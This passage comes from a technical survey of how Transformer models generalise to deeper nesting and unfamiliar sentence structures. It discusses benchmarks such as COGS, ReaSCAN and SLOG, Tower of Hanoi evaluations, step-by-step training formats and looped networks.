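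The third model gives practical support to the argument that COGS sentences do not require the decoder loop. It was trained on examples no more than two levels deep, yet it got most of the deeper prepositional phrases entirely right in a single pass.

The network's errors on clauses again involve length. Most often, it assigned a distant verb as the parent of the main verb, which should have had no parent. The two verbs were often more than 16 words apart, the largest distance that the network's relative position encoding could represent. A sentence with that many words between two verbs has a chain of clauses between them, so even this test does not separate the input's depth from its length.

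### More layers

A network that combines phrases level by level needs a layer for each level, so deeper networks might handle more deeply nested sentences better. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste et al., 2023) tested this with decoders of up to 32 layers. Extra layers normally make a model larger, which could help for other reasons, so Petty and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward step as they added layers. This kept the number of parameters constant at each of three sizes (41, 134 and 374 million). They trained every model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on COGS.

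Among the largest models, overall accuracy across the 21 kinds of new sentence rose from 21.5% with one layer to 66.2% with two, 72.4% with four and 78.8% with 32. Nearly all of the improvement was on sentences that put words in new places within familiar structures. Even the deepest of these models systematically failed on new structures. An overall score can hide this failure, because only three of the 21 kinds test new structures, and a model that gets all three wrong can still score 86% by getting the other 18 right.

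This result fits the earlier analysis, in which a few layers are enough to find the links in these sentences, but it does not show that layers are irrelevant to nesting in general. Merrill and Sabharwal's models could track longer series of shuffles when they had more layers, because each result depends on earlier ones. More layers also helped on COGS once the model no longer had to write out its answer. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, going from two layers to six raised the tagging model's score on deeper prepositional phrases from 68% to 82%, though it lowered its scores on some other kinds of sentence.

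### When the training examples leave the rule open

A model can also fail a depth test because its training examples fit more than one rule. In ReaSCAN, a test from 2021, a model reads a command and sees a grid of six by six cells with coloured objects. It must output the moves that take an agent to the right object. Some training commands have two conditions joined by "and", as in "push the cylinder that is in the same column as the green circle and in the same row as the red square". Both conditions there apply to the cylinder. The depth test replaces "and" with a second "that is":

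push the cylinder that is in the same column as the green circle that is in the same row as the red square.

Now the second condition applies to the green circle, so the model must find the right circle before it can find the right cylinder. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, trained a Transformer that averaged 82% on ReaSCAN's seven tests of generalisation but scored only 27% on this one. They argue that the test is unfair because no training command contains "that is" twice, and in the commands that do occur, "and" and "that is" both add a condition on the target. The training data therefore doesn't show that a second "that is" describes the object mentioned just before it.

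Two checks support this. When Sikarwar and colleagues replaced "and" with "that is" in test commands, the model's output stayed the same in 93.5% of cases. When they replaced the second "that is" with "and" in the depth test, the output stayed the same in 93% of cases. The model was consistently following a rule its training examples allowed.

They then added commands of the disputed kind to the training set and tested the model on commands with one more level, where it got 85.6% right. This is some of the clearest evidence that a trained Transformer can go beyond its training depth. The answer is a route across a small grid, so it does not get longer with depth, and the inner description has to be resolved before the outer one, unlike the links in COGS. In a simpler version of the task, one layer was enough to find an object by its size, colour and shape, but a description that referred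 to a second object required two layers. However, the test covers only one additional level, and a fixed stack would eventually run out of layers if it used one for each level.

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, analyse what the COGS training set supports, without training any model. They describe each word by its path from the root of the sentence, such as "theme, then on" for "table" in "ate the cake on the table". They then merge certain paths, as a learner would if it ignored the difference between them. They count a test sentence as covered if, after merging, the training set supports both its structure and the word in each place.

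With no merging, the training set covers none of the deeper clauses. When all paths that end in the same relation are merged, it covers 99.8% of them, but only 22% of the deeper prepositional phrases. Covering 98.5% of those phrases required a coarser scheme that also treats "in", "on" and "beside" as a single relation. Maeda and colleagues consider that scheme too coarse, because it leaves only two sentence structures in the training set. Yet Bruns's program gives the three prepositions the same tag when it hides the nouns after them, and distinguishes them only when it writes out a link. A learner may therefore need to ignore the difference between the prepositions in one step and use it in another, which a single merging scheme cannot express.

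The two depth tests in COGS both range from depth three to depth twelve, but coverage indicates that they require different things of a learner. Coverage is not a prediction of accuracy, however, and it depends on merges that Maeda and colleagues chose by hand.

### Adding deeper examples to the training set

Several methods raise scores on the depth tests by generating extra training data. Yao and Koller sampled new logical forms from a grammar, turned them into sentences with a model trained in the reverse direction, and added the pairs to T5's training set. They compared three ways of setting the probability of each grammar rule. The scores are for the notation without variables.

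| Rule probabilities for the added examples | Deeper prepositional phrases | Deeper clauses |
|---|---|---|
| No added examples | 24.1% | 32.3% |
| As in the training set | 51.2% | 43.5% |
| Equal for all alternatives | 87.8% | 50.7% |
| As in the test set | 96.7% | 95.1% |

The scores follow the depth of the added examples. Probabilities from the test set produced examples spread evenly over all depths. Equal probabilities produced moderately shallow prepositional phrases and extremely shallow clauses. Yao and Koller suggest that deep clauses come up less often than deep prepositional phrases because each further clause takes two grammar rules and each further phrase only one. For prepositional phrases, they found that accuracy was related to the greatest depth in the training data.

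Yao and Koller also infer that deeper structures are hard for Transformers even when the inputs are not longer. The two best training sets have logical forms of similar average length, 17.0 and 17.5 tokens, but differ in the depth of their examples and in the scores they produce. The inference is plausible, but it rests on averages over whole training sets, in which most examples are short. The set with more deep examples also has more very long examples, and these may explain its higher scores.

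Other methods are similar. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) learns a grammar from the training examples and uses it to generate new ones, with an option to favour deeper structures. This raised T5's score from 89.8% to 99.5% across all 21 kinds of new COGS sentence, in the notation without variables. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) recombines pieces of existing examples. One combination puts "Liam was told that Peter hoped that" in front of a sentence with a clause of its own, which increases the depth from two to three.

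These are reasonable ways to build a better parser, but the depths they add to the training data are no longer unseen. Bruns contrasts added data, which help with the depths they demonstrate, with the hand-written program, whose rules apply at any depth. The generalisation comes from the grammar, and the network then learns from the grammar's output. A fair evaluation of depth generalisation has to count these examples as training data and test at greater depths.

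### The Tower of Hanoi and the length of the answer

In some recursive tasks, the answer grows so fast with depth that it soon exceeds what a model is able to write. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The usual solution is recursive: move the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the smaller discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

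M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, starting from M(0) = 0,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer. The models had to list every move. Their accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough, which Shojaee and colleagues interpreted as a limit on the models' reasoning. But the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, a full list takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve discs and 82,000 for thirteen, so no model could have given a complete answer for thirteen or more discs, even if it could work out every move.

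Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply written with the AI model Claude Opus. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original study have no solution. When he asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves, instead of the moves themselves, several models produced a correct one for fifteen discs in under 5,000 tokens. But he assumed that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, which greatly overstates the length of a plain list, and he later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. Writing a program is also a weak test of whether a model can carry out the recursion, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise.

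The budget does not explain failures on smaller puzzles. Listing the moves for ten discs takes only about 10,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues observed that models wrote less intermediate text as they approached the sizes at which they failed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) let models solve the puzzle in stages, and they still had trouble at around eight discs, or 255 moves.

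These failures are not necessarily failures of recursion, however, because the Tower of Hanoi can also be solved without it. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc one peg further in a fixed direction. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. The player needs to know the current position and which kind of move is due, but doesn't have to keep track of nested goals.

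The long list does require a very low error rate. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete 90% of ten-disc puzzles but only 4% of fifteen-disc ones. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) kept errors low by asking a language model for one move at a time, under a rule of the kind just described, and choosing each move by a vote among repeated answers. Their system solved the twenty-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The number of discs therefore measures how long a system can go without an error at least as much as it measures recursion depth.

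### Designing a test of depth

The most direct way to separate depth from length is to compare sentences that differ only in depth. The same words can often be arranged in both ways:

| Sentence | Words | Prepositional modifiers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma gave the ball in the box to the girl in the house | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Emma gave the ball in the box in the house to the girl | 13 | 2 | 2 |

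The logical forms of these two sentences also have the same number of tokens. With six modifiers, the first sentence would have depth three on each noun, and the second would have depth six on one noun. The training set would have to include modifiers on both nouns, since otherwise the first sentence would test an unfamiliar position. It would also need shallow sentences as long as the deepest test sentences, so that every position, variable name and answer length occurs in training. If a model then does well on the shallow sentence in each pair and badly on the deep one, depth is the likely cause. Comparing sentences of different lengths but the same depth measures the effect of length alone.

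Tests need to account for output length separately, because a decoder does another round of computation for each token it writes. A test of a single pass should use a question with a one-token answer, such as "Is the box in the house?", and allow no tokens before the answer. A test of the decoder loop should record how many tokens the model writes before its answer. Both tests should set an output limit that leaves room to spare for the correct answer, and count answers cut off by the limit separately from wrong ones.

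Test reports should give a score for each depth rather than one score for a range such as three to twelve. Reporting the share of correct links alongside the share of perfect answers also helps, because longer answers are less likely to be perfect even when the share of correct links stays constant. If the task concerns meaning, consistently renaming variables should not count as an error. Results should also come from more than one training run, because scores can vary widely between runs. Bruns's 20 runs on deeper prepositional phrases had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, although they differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training examples.

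The training data need as much scrutiny as the test. Their maximum depth has to be measured across all the examples, including any generated ones and, for a pretrained model, the text it was trained on earlier, whose nesting is much harder to establish. The training examples must also rule out alternatives to the intended rule. Those in ReaSCAN's original depth test did not, and Sikarwar and colleagues fixed this by adding a level of nesting to both the training set and the test. Finally, the test should include items for which a simpler rule, such as choosing the nearest noun, gives the wrong answer. Otherwise a high score at depth twelve may mean only that the simpler rule works at every depth.

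## Training a model to write out the recursive steps

A decoder can evaluate nested formulas of any depth if it writes the right intermediate tokens, but a training set of only questions and answers does not show what those tokens should be. Including the steps in the training data often helps a model with expressions longer or deeper than those it was trained on. How much it helps depends on the form of the steps and on how much earlier text the model reads at each step.

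### One expression in four formats

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of every result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which is cut to 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A training set can present this calculation in several ways.

| Format | What the model learns to write | What it reads as it writes |
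|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 7 | The expression |
| Full trace | Every operation and its result in one text, ending in 7 | The expression and everything written so far |
| Rewriting in separate runs | add(square(4), 1), then add(6, 1), then 7 | The latest version of the expression |
| Separate calls | 4 for double(2), then 6 for the square, then 7 | The current subproblem and any results returned to it |

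The answer-only format requires a single pass to do all three operations, while the other formats require at most one new operation per result. The rewritten lines in Feng and colleagues' proof form a full trace because the decoder can attend to all of them.

### Feeding each step back in

Ruiz, Ainslie and Ontañón (2021), in *Iterative Decoding for Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, tested the format with separate runs, which they call iterative decoding. One of their tasks was PCFG, Hupkes and colleagues' language of instructions for editing strings. If "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, an instruction with three operations unfolds from the right:

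swap repeat copy A B C

swap repeat A B C

swap A B C A B C

C B C A B A

Each line is the correct output for the line above it, so this instruction provides three training examples. During testing, a program feeds each output back in as the next input until the model writes an end marker.

Ruiz and colleagues trained encoder-decoders on instructions with up to eight operations and tested them on instructions with nine or more. Both methods used the same number of training steps.

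| Model | Whole answer at once | One operation per run |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 34.2% | 45.7% |
| Relative positions | 65.1% | 91.9% |
| Relative positions and a copying mechanism | 63.9% | 93.3% |

Iterative decoding helped much more in models that could also handle long strings, since a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Iterative decoding also makes the test easier, because one correct step turns an instruction with nine operations into one with eight, a size that appeared in training. The test sorts instructions by their number of operations, so it does not separate depth from length.

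The other main task was to pair every number in one list with every letter in another, so that "2 5" and "e f" give "2 e 2 f 5 e 5 f". The training lists had at most five items. Ruiz and colleagues compared steps that produce a whole row (one number paired with every letter) and steps that produce a single pair.

| Test lists | Whole answer at once | One row per run | One pair per run |
|---|---|---|---|
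| 6 numbers, 5 letters | 14.3% | 89.2% | 100% |
| 5 numbers, 6 letters | 12.2% | 0% | 99.5% |
| 6 numbers, 6 letters | 1.1% | 0% | 98.7% |

The model trained on rows could usually produce an extra row, but never an extra pair within a row. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that on these tasks ordinary sequence-to-sequence models, which write the whole answer in one go, do not learn iterations that the training data do not unroll. These models already use the decoder loop to write their answers, so the loop alone was not enough. However, a sixth letter also makes each row longer than any row in training, whereas a pair always has two tokens. The models may have failed because of the longer output rather than the extra iteration.

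Writing out the steps can also make a task harder. On CFQ, a test of turning English questions into database queries, iterative decoding scored 32.5%, compared with 37.1% for the ordinary method. The parts of each query are in alphabetical order, so the model had to work out at every step which part came next. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that this gave it more chances to make a mistake.

### Shortcuts inside trained models

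A model that sees only answers may learn a rule quite unlike the recursive one. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, studied the task of adding one to a binary number. Under the recursive rule, a final 0 becomes 1, while a final 1 becomes 0 and one is added to the rest of the number. Each 1 at the end of the number adds a level of recursion, so 1011 needs two levels to become 1100.

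Small encoder-decoders trained on the numbers from 1 to 131,072 became almost perfect on most inputs. To find out how, Zhang and colleagues changed digits and position encodings as the models wrote. A model that wrote the highest digit first had learned to find the run of ones at the end and copy every digit before the 0 that preceded it. It then replaced that 0 and the ones with a 1 followed by zeros.

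This rule doesn't cover numbers such as 1111, which have no 0 to replace. These numbers have the greatest recursion depth for their length, and only 17 of the 131,072 training numbers are like this. The reconstructed rule implies that the model will get them wrong, and it did every time. In 91% of these failures, the model wrote one zero too few, such as 1000 instead of 10000.

When the lowest digit came first, the model used the decoder loop. It wrote zeros until it reached the place for a 1, and then copied the remaining digits. It chose between these two stages by checking whether its output already contained a 1. When Zhang and colleagues changed an earlier 0 in the output to a 1, the model switched to copying, and in 93% of cases it copied the rest perfectly.

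A method can be correct without being recursive, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Zhang and colleagues regard both of the model's methods as non-recursive shortcuts, but writing zeros, then a 1, then a copy of the rest gives the right answer for every number. The highest-digit rule failed because it lacked a case, and repeating the rare examples in the training data improved it considerably. But Zhang and colleagues had to know what the model had learned before they could tell which examples to repeat.

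The tree experiments compared two orders for listing the labels. The first puts each label before those of its branches, which is also the order in the written input, so a model only has to drop the brackets. The second puts each label between those of its left and right branches, so a model has to find where the left branch ends. Models trained on 20,000 trees learned the first order but failed completely on the second, even though the test trees were no deeper than those in training.

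Single steps were much easier to learn. On the binary task, models with one or two layers learned to carry out one step of the recursion with over 99% accuracy, even on numbers 18 to 20 digits longer than those in training. The difficulty is therefore mostly in combining steps. GPT-4 had the same problem when given worked examples in its prompt. For trees of depth five in the harder order, its first answer was right 50% of the time without written steps and 10% with a full trace.

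### Formats that suit a Transformer

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* offers an explanation of why some formats help. It conjectures that a decoder trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. One set of weights must be able to compute the next token at every length. A short program in RASP-L, a restricted form of RASP, must describe that computation. The training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on that data.

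A RASP-L program can compare positions and move to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do other arithmetic with positions. For example, position vectors trained for halving a position in a 20-token sequence may not work in a 50-token one.

Models generalised well on four tasks with short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. To copy such a string, the model looks in the original for the symbol it has just written, then writes the one after it. Repeated symbols make this search ambiguous, and models generalised badly when copying strings that contained them. They also generalised badly on addition and parity, where accuracy was no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

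Changing the format made the last two learnable:

| Task | Original format | Easier format |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 54 + 37 > 91 | a5 b4 + a3 b7 > b1 a9 |
| Parity | 00110 > even | a0 b0 c1 d1 e0 > + c − d + |

The letters let the model find matching digits without calculating positions. The model writes the sum from its lowest digit, so each carry depends on digits it has just processed. For parity, the model writes the letter of each 1, followed by the running parity (+ for even, − for odd). After training on strings of up to 40 bits, every parity model had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings. Most addition models trained on more than 40 digits had perfect accuracy on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries.

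Models that wrote the highest digit first could also use the letters, but failed on those long carries. They succeeded once the training examples contained carries of all lengths, which supports the condition about varied data. The condition about short programs also explains why some written steps reduce accuracy. When models had to find the most frequent symbol, intermediate tokens that required sorting made even the final answer less accurate. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) likewise finds that written reasoning can help or harm length generalisation, depending on the structure of the task.

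These experiments concern length rather than nesting. Bruns's program for nested phrases divides the number of tokens written so far by five. RASP-L does not allow this kind of arithmetic on positions, so the program is not a RASP-L program as it stands, and the conjecture gives no reason to expect a model to learn it in training.

Later work has largely confirmed the conjecture's predictions. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a more precisely defined language based on counting that cannot express parity, and proved a guarantee for an idealised form of training. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), C-RASP predicts which tasks generalise even among those in TC0, so it is a better guide than whether a Transformer could compute the task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer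 Length Generalization* (2026) trained models on strings of up to 200 symbols from regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell steadily for the others.

The proposed mechanism, that training tends to find the shortest program that fits the data, has less support. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations, so it may not easily find a short program even if one exists. A comparison of different programs for parity also suggests that program length is the wrong measure.

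### Solutions that training does not find

That comparison comes from *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a programming language with loops and a compiler that turns its programs into Transformer weights. The compiled networks are looped Transformers with a single repeated layer, so they need no intermediate tokens. A program defines variables at each position, attention heads that fetch variables from other positions, and rules for the feed-forward step, such as "if the position on the left is finished and this one is not, update this one".

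In the step-by-step parity program by Shaw and colleagues, every position starts with its own bit, and only the leftmost counts as finished. In each layer, the next position combines its bit with the result on its left and is then finished. For 1 0 1, the middle position gets 1 in the first layer, and the last gets 0 (even) in the second. A string of n bits takes n − 1 layers. The group also wrote programs for addition and for SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The SCAN program builds a tree and gets every example right.

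Ordinary training did not produce anything as good as the SCAN program. That program may need 512 layers, so Shaw and colleagues trained networks with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers. All of them generalised poorly, and adding layers did not help.

They used two methods to find out why such solutions are missed. One trains the feed-forward step on the values of the program's variables before and after every layer, which shows the network the steps of the computation without making it write tokens. The other removes every rule and condition the program does not need for the training examples. If the reduced program fails on the test, the training examples do not fully determine the solution, even when they include the steps.

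For parity, the training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings 21 to 40.

| Program | What the reduced version can do |
|---|---|
| Step by step, absolute positions | Fails on strings longer than those in training |
| Step by step, relative positions | Works at every length |
| Counts the ones, then checks whether the total is even | Fails on strings with more ones than any in training |

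Networks trained on a program's steps succeeded and failed in the same way as that program's reduced version. Networks trained only on answers behaved like the counting program. They handled some longer strings, but not strings with more ones than any in training.

The reduced counting program has 31 rules, compared with seven for the step-by-step program with relative positions, so training did not favour the program with fewer rules in these networks. But the counting program needs only one layer. If training generally favours methods that need few layers, a network would tend to learn a shallow method that works at the training depths instead of a loop that works at any depth.

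Other looped networks have done better without written steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) checked the final answer after a number of rounds that depended on the problem's size, which improved generalisation to longer inputs. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a looped model trained on true/false formulas of depths one to eight was still over 90% accurate at depth 14, where guessing would give 50%. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), which studies nested arithmetic and true/false formulas, reports perfect length generalisation in tiny looped networks. The failures on SCAN and parity are therefore not a general limit on what looped networks can learn.

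### What the model reads at each step

Even a model that writes every intermediate result may fail just beyond its training depth. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) trained models to write the value of every operation in a nested expression, and counted an answer as correct only if every value was right. The model that did best at depth five, the greatest depth in training, scored 99.6% there but only 33% at depth six. These were masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in any order rather than from left to right.

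*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) divides each step between two networks. One finds the parts of an expression that are ready to evaluate, and the other replaces them with their values. The system then repeats this on the shorter expression. After training up to depth five, it got 66.7% of true/false formulas right at depth 12, compared with 51.8% for a model that gave only the answer. This is a modest gain, since a system that could solve a third of the formulas and guessed the rest would also score about 67%. A model that repeated the steps without dividing them this way fell to zero accuracy by depth eight.

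Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters how much of the trace a model has in its context. They trained the same six-layer Transformer on the same calculations in two formats, as full traces and as separate calls. The training traces had at most 595 tokens.

| Length of test trace, relative to 595 tokens | Full trace | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
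| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The answers are single digits, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to shortcuts. For example, if the result of an inner calculation often equals the final answer in training, a model that sees the full trace can learn to copy that result. They proved that a Transformer needs only a constant number of extra layers to ignore the irrelevant parts of a trace, so the problem lies in learning rather than in what the network can compute.

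Length may be another cause, because longer full traces extend beyond the positions used in training, while most separate calls stay short. Separate calls became less accurate once some of them were longer than any in training. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained on recursion up to ten levels deep and tested at greater depths. Accuracy fell steadily with full traces and stayed high with separate calls. Deeper recursion usually makes traces longer too, so length may have contributed to the drop.

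Splitting the work into calls also helps large pretrained models. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested several of them on evaluating nested functions, such as bell(4), where "bell" is defined using "door" and "door" using "lamp". The prompt had the same number of lines at every nesting depth, and the models could write at most eight tokens. Accuracy was 88% to 100% for one function, at most 52% for four and at most 15% for eight. With eight functions, evaluating one per call, from the innermost outwards, was more accurate than giving each call as many functions as the model seemed able to handle.

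Researchers are now training models to make such calls themselves. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a model trained on 2,479 dialogues about invented tasks learns to solve one task in a chain and hand the rest to a fresh call. This is tail recursion, so the system can discard the earlier call's working. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) handles ordinary procedure calls, in which the outer call has to resume. The model writes the variables of each unfinished call into the text, so the text grows with the depth of nesting.

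## Phrases in unfamiliar positions

Trained Transformers also fail on some sentences with very little nesting. In the COGS training sentences, a noun with a prepositional phrase attached is always the object of the verb, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". One of the structural tests in COGS attaches such phrases to the subject instead, as in "The cake on the plate burned".

This sentence has six words, one level of nesting and a short logical form, so neither depth nor length can explain a failure on it. *ReCOGS* lists nine earlier models, some of them pretrained, that all score 0% on this test. All nine write their answers through the decoder loop, so the lack of a loop can't explain the failures either. Bruns's hand-written program gets all of these sentences right in the original notation, which shows that a Transformer can do the task and that the problem is learning to do it.

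### What the training data leave open

Wu, Manning and Potts object in *ReCOGS* that the test may be unfair. A learner who sees modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that they belong only there. Languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways, and people presumably learn some of these differences from what they never hear. Wei adds that whether a modifier sounds natural on an English subject depends on the verb and its meaning. In Japanese, Korean and Turkish, modifiers come before the noun, so the test does not apply directly to those languages.

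The objection is weaker here than for ReaSCAN's depth test, where the training commands also fitted a second rule that gave a definite answer. A learner who decided that subjects never take modifiers would have to treat "The cake on the plate burned" as ungrammatical, but would have no reason to answer that the plate burned. The kind of error a model makes is therefore more informative than its score.

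The notation creates another obstacle. COGS numbers its variables by word position. In training, modifiers attach only to objects, which come late in a sentence, so a modifier's link always contains fairly high numbers and follows the verb's links. For "The cake on the plate burned", the correct formula has to put the modifier's link first, with the low numbers 1 and 4. Wu and colleagues found that their models never began the list of links this way.

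### Training examples that move the modifier

Wu and colleagues tried to remove these obstacles by changing some training sentences. In 5% of the training examples with a prepositional phrase, they moved an object and its modifier to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended", where the box is still what someone lent. This is called preposing. They also inserted the filler word "um" one to three times, which shifts the numbers without affecting the meaning.

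The last change adds participial phrases to both subjects and objects in 15% of the training examples, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". In one version, these phrases have their own label in the logical form. In an easier version, they share the label "nmod" with prepositional phrases. The table gives average accuracy on modified subjects over 20 runs.

| Change to the training set | Transformer | Recurrent network |
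|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Preposing | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Preposing and filler words | 20.5% | 8.7% |
| Participial phrases, own label | 24.7% | 54.9% |
| Participial phrases, shared label | 82.7% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures were mostly due to the way COGS names variables. The first two changes only partly support this, because the Transformer still gets about 80% of the sentences wrong. Training on participial phrases varies the numbers, but it also shows the model how to treat a modified subject. In "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", for example, the leaf froze, even though "the spaceship" is next to the verb. After such training, the test measures only whether a model extends this treatment to another kind of modifier.

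The two versions with participial phrases have the same input sentences and differ only in an output label. Sharing the label raised the Transformer's score by 58 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in writing a familiar label at an unfamiliar place in the formula.

### The noun nearest the verb

The 20 small Transformers that Bruns trained on ReCOGS_pos averaged only 19.7% on modified subjects, although their training set includes preposed objects and filler words. This is close to the 20.5% in the table. Extra layers did not help, as ten models with one more layer in both the encoder and the decoder averaged 16.2%, and ten with two more averaged 19.3%.

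Bruns hypothesised that, without its mask for nouns inside prepositional phrases, the hand-written program would make errors by choosing the noun nearest the verb. For "the girl on the stool drew a frog", it would output that the stool drew the frog. This is an attraction error, in which a nearby noun inside a modifier replaces the correct noun. People make a related mistake when they write "the key to the cabinets are missing".

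Bruns tested the hypothesis on ten trained models' answers to sentences with one verb and an agent on its left. In 767 of these answers, exactly one part of the logical form was wrong. The wrong part was the agent in 765 cases, and in 740 of those the model had named the modifier noun nearest the verb. When the subject had two nested modifiers, as in "the girl on the stool on the table", a model could have picked either of two wrong nouns. All 22 answers with a single error on such sentences named the noun nearer the verb.

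The pattern is very clear but covers only a minority of the failures. If the ten models were about as accurate as the average, they gave roughly 8,000 wrong answers, and the 767 are about a tenth of those. Bruns notes that answers with several errors are common and that the analysis does not explain them.

Bruns also used the hypothesis to predict that models would struggle with some sentences whose subject has no modifier. In "Emma gave a cat a fish", the cat is the recipient and the fish is the theme. The training set has sentences of this form with a modifier on the theme, but none with a modifier on the recipient, such as "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish". A model that simply takes the nouns after the verb in order would make the mat the theme. Ten models averaged only 13% on sentences with a modified recipient, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points between runs.

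### Whether the models combine phrases

Bruns takes these results as evidence that the models have a flat representation, in which "a cat on the mat" is never a single unit. If a model had the rule that a noun phrase plus a modifier is also a noun phrase, it could put the result wherever a noun phrase can go, including in new positions. The results are good evidence that these small models do not apply that rule everywhere.

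These results are weaker evidence that the models never combine phrases. A model could have learned to build "a cat on the mat" as a unit, but only in positions where it has seen modifiers. Such a model would also fail on new positions, and might then fall back on the nearest noun. Consistent with this, when Bruns added sentences with modified recipients to the training set, accuracy on modified subjects was 22%, not significantly different from before. The models apparently did not apply what they learned about one position to another.

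A flat method can also succeed, as Bruns's own program does by masking. The errors therefore show that the trained models lack both a general rule for combining phrases and a general mask, but they don't show how the models represent a phrase in a familiar position. Bruns also does not rule out that much deeper networks might learn tree-like representations.

### Seventeen kinds of new structure

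*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends the three structural tests in COGS to 17, with 1,000 sentences each. Some tests use relative clauses, such as "that Max held" in "the dog that Max held". Others use questions in which "who" or "what" stands for a missing part of the sentence.

| Group | Categories | Example of a training sentence | Example of a test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recursion depth | 6 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | The same with five to twelve phrases, or with three |
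| Modifiers in new positions | 4 | Noah saw the cat that froze | The cat that froze smiled |
| New missing parts | 2 | What did Emma see? | Who did Noah give the cake to? |
| New kinds of question | 5 | Who saw the cat? | What did Emma say that the cat found? |

The training set also contains 200 standalone modified noun phrases, such as "the cat on the table". In these phrases, modifiers appear at early word positions, which is evidence that a modifier does not need a verb before it. This partly answers the objection about fairness.

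Li and colleagues trained a small Transformer from scratch and adapted two pretrained models, T5 and the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They ignored the order of the links and the choice of variable numbers when scoring. Overall accuracy was 27.1% for the small Transformer, 40.6% for T5 and 40.1% for LLaMA. The results for prepositional phrases in new positions help separate two kinds of mistake.

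| Sentence | From scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish | 0% | 0.8% | 28.9% |

In the last two sentences, the word "mat" comes between the verb and a noun that belongs to it. All three models find these sentences hardest, and the third is of a kind that Bruns later predicted would be hard, without knowing of this result. In the second sentence, no noun separates the verb from a noun that belongs to it, but models often interpret the fish as being on the mat. Li and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to attach a prepositional phrase to the noun phrase right after the verb, a rule that fits the training data. The rule doesn't cause errors in the first sentence because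 no noun phrase directly follows the verb.

A verb can also attract a noun that belongs to another verb. In "Emma gave a cat that slept a fish", models tended to treat the fish as the object of "slept", the verb next to it, which left "gave" with the cat as its theme and no recipient. T5 and LLaMA got less than 1% of such sentences right.

### Parsers with built-in operations

AM-Parser scored 70.8%, the highest of the systems that Li and colleagues tested. It has two built-in operations, "apply" and "modify". A neural network based on BERT, a pretrained Transformer encoder, gives each word a small piece of graph. The piece for "burned", for example, is a burning event with an empty slot for its theme. The network also predicts which words combine and by which operation. A fixed procedure then carries out the operations and turns the resulting graph into a logical form.

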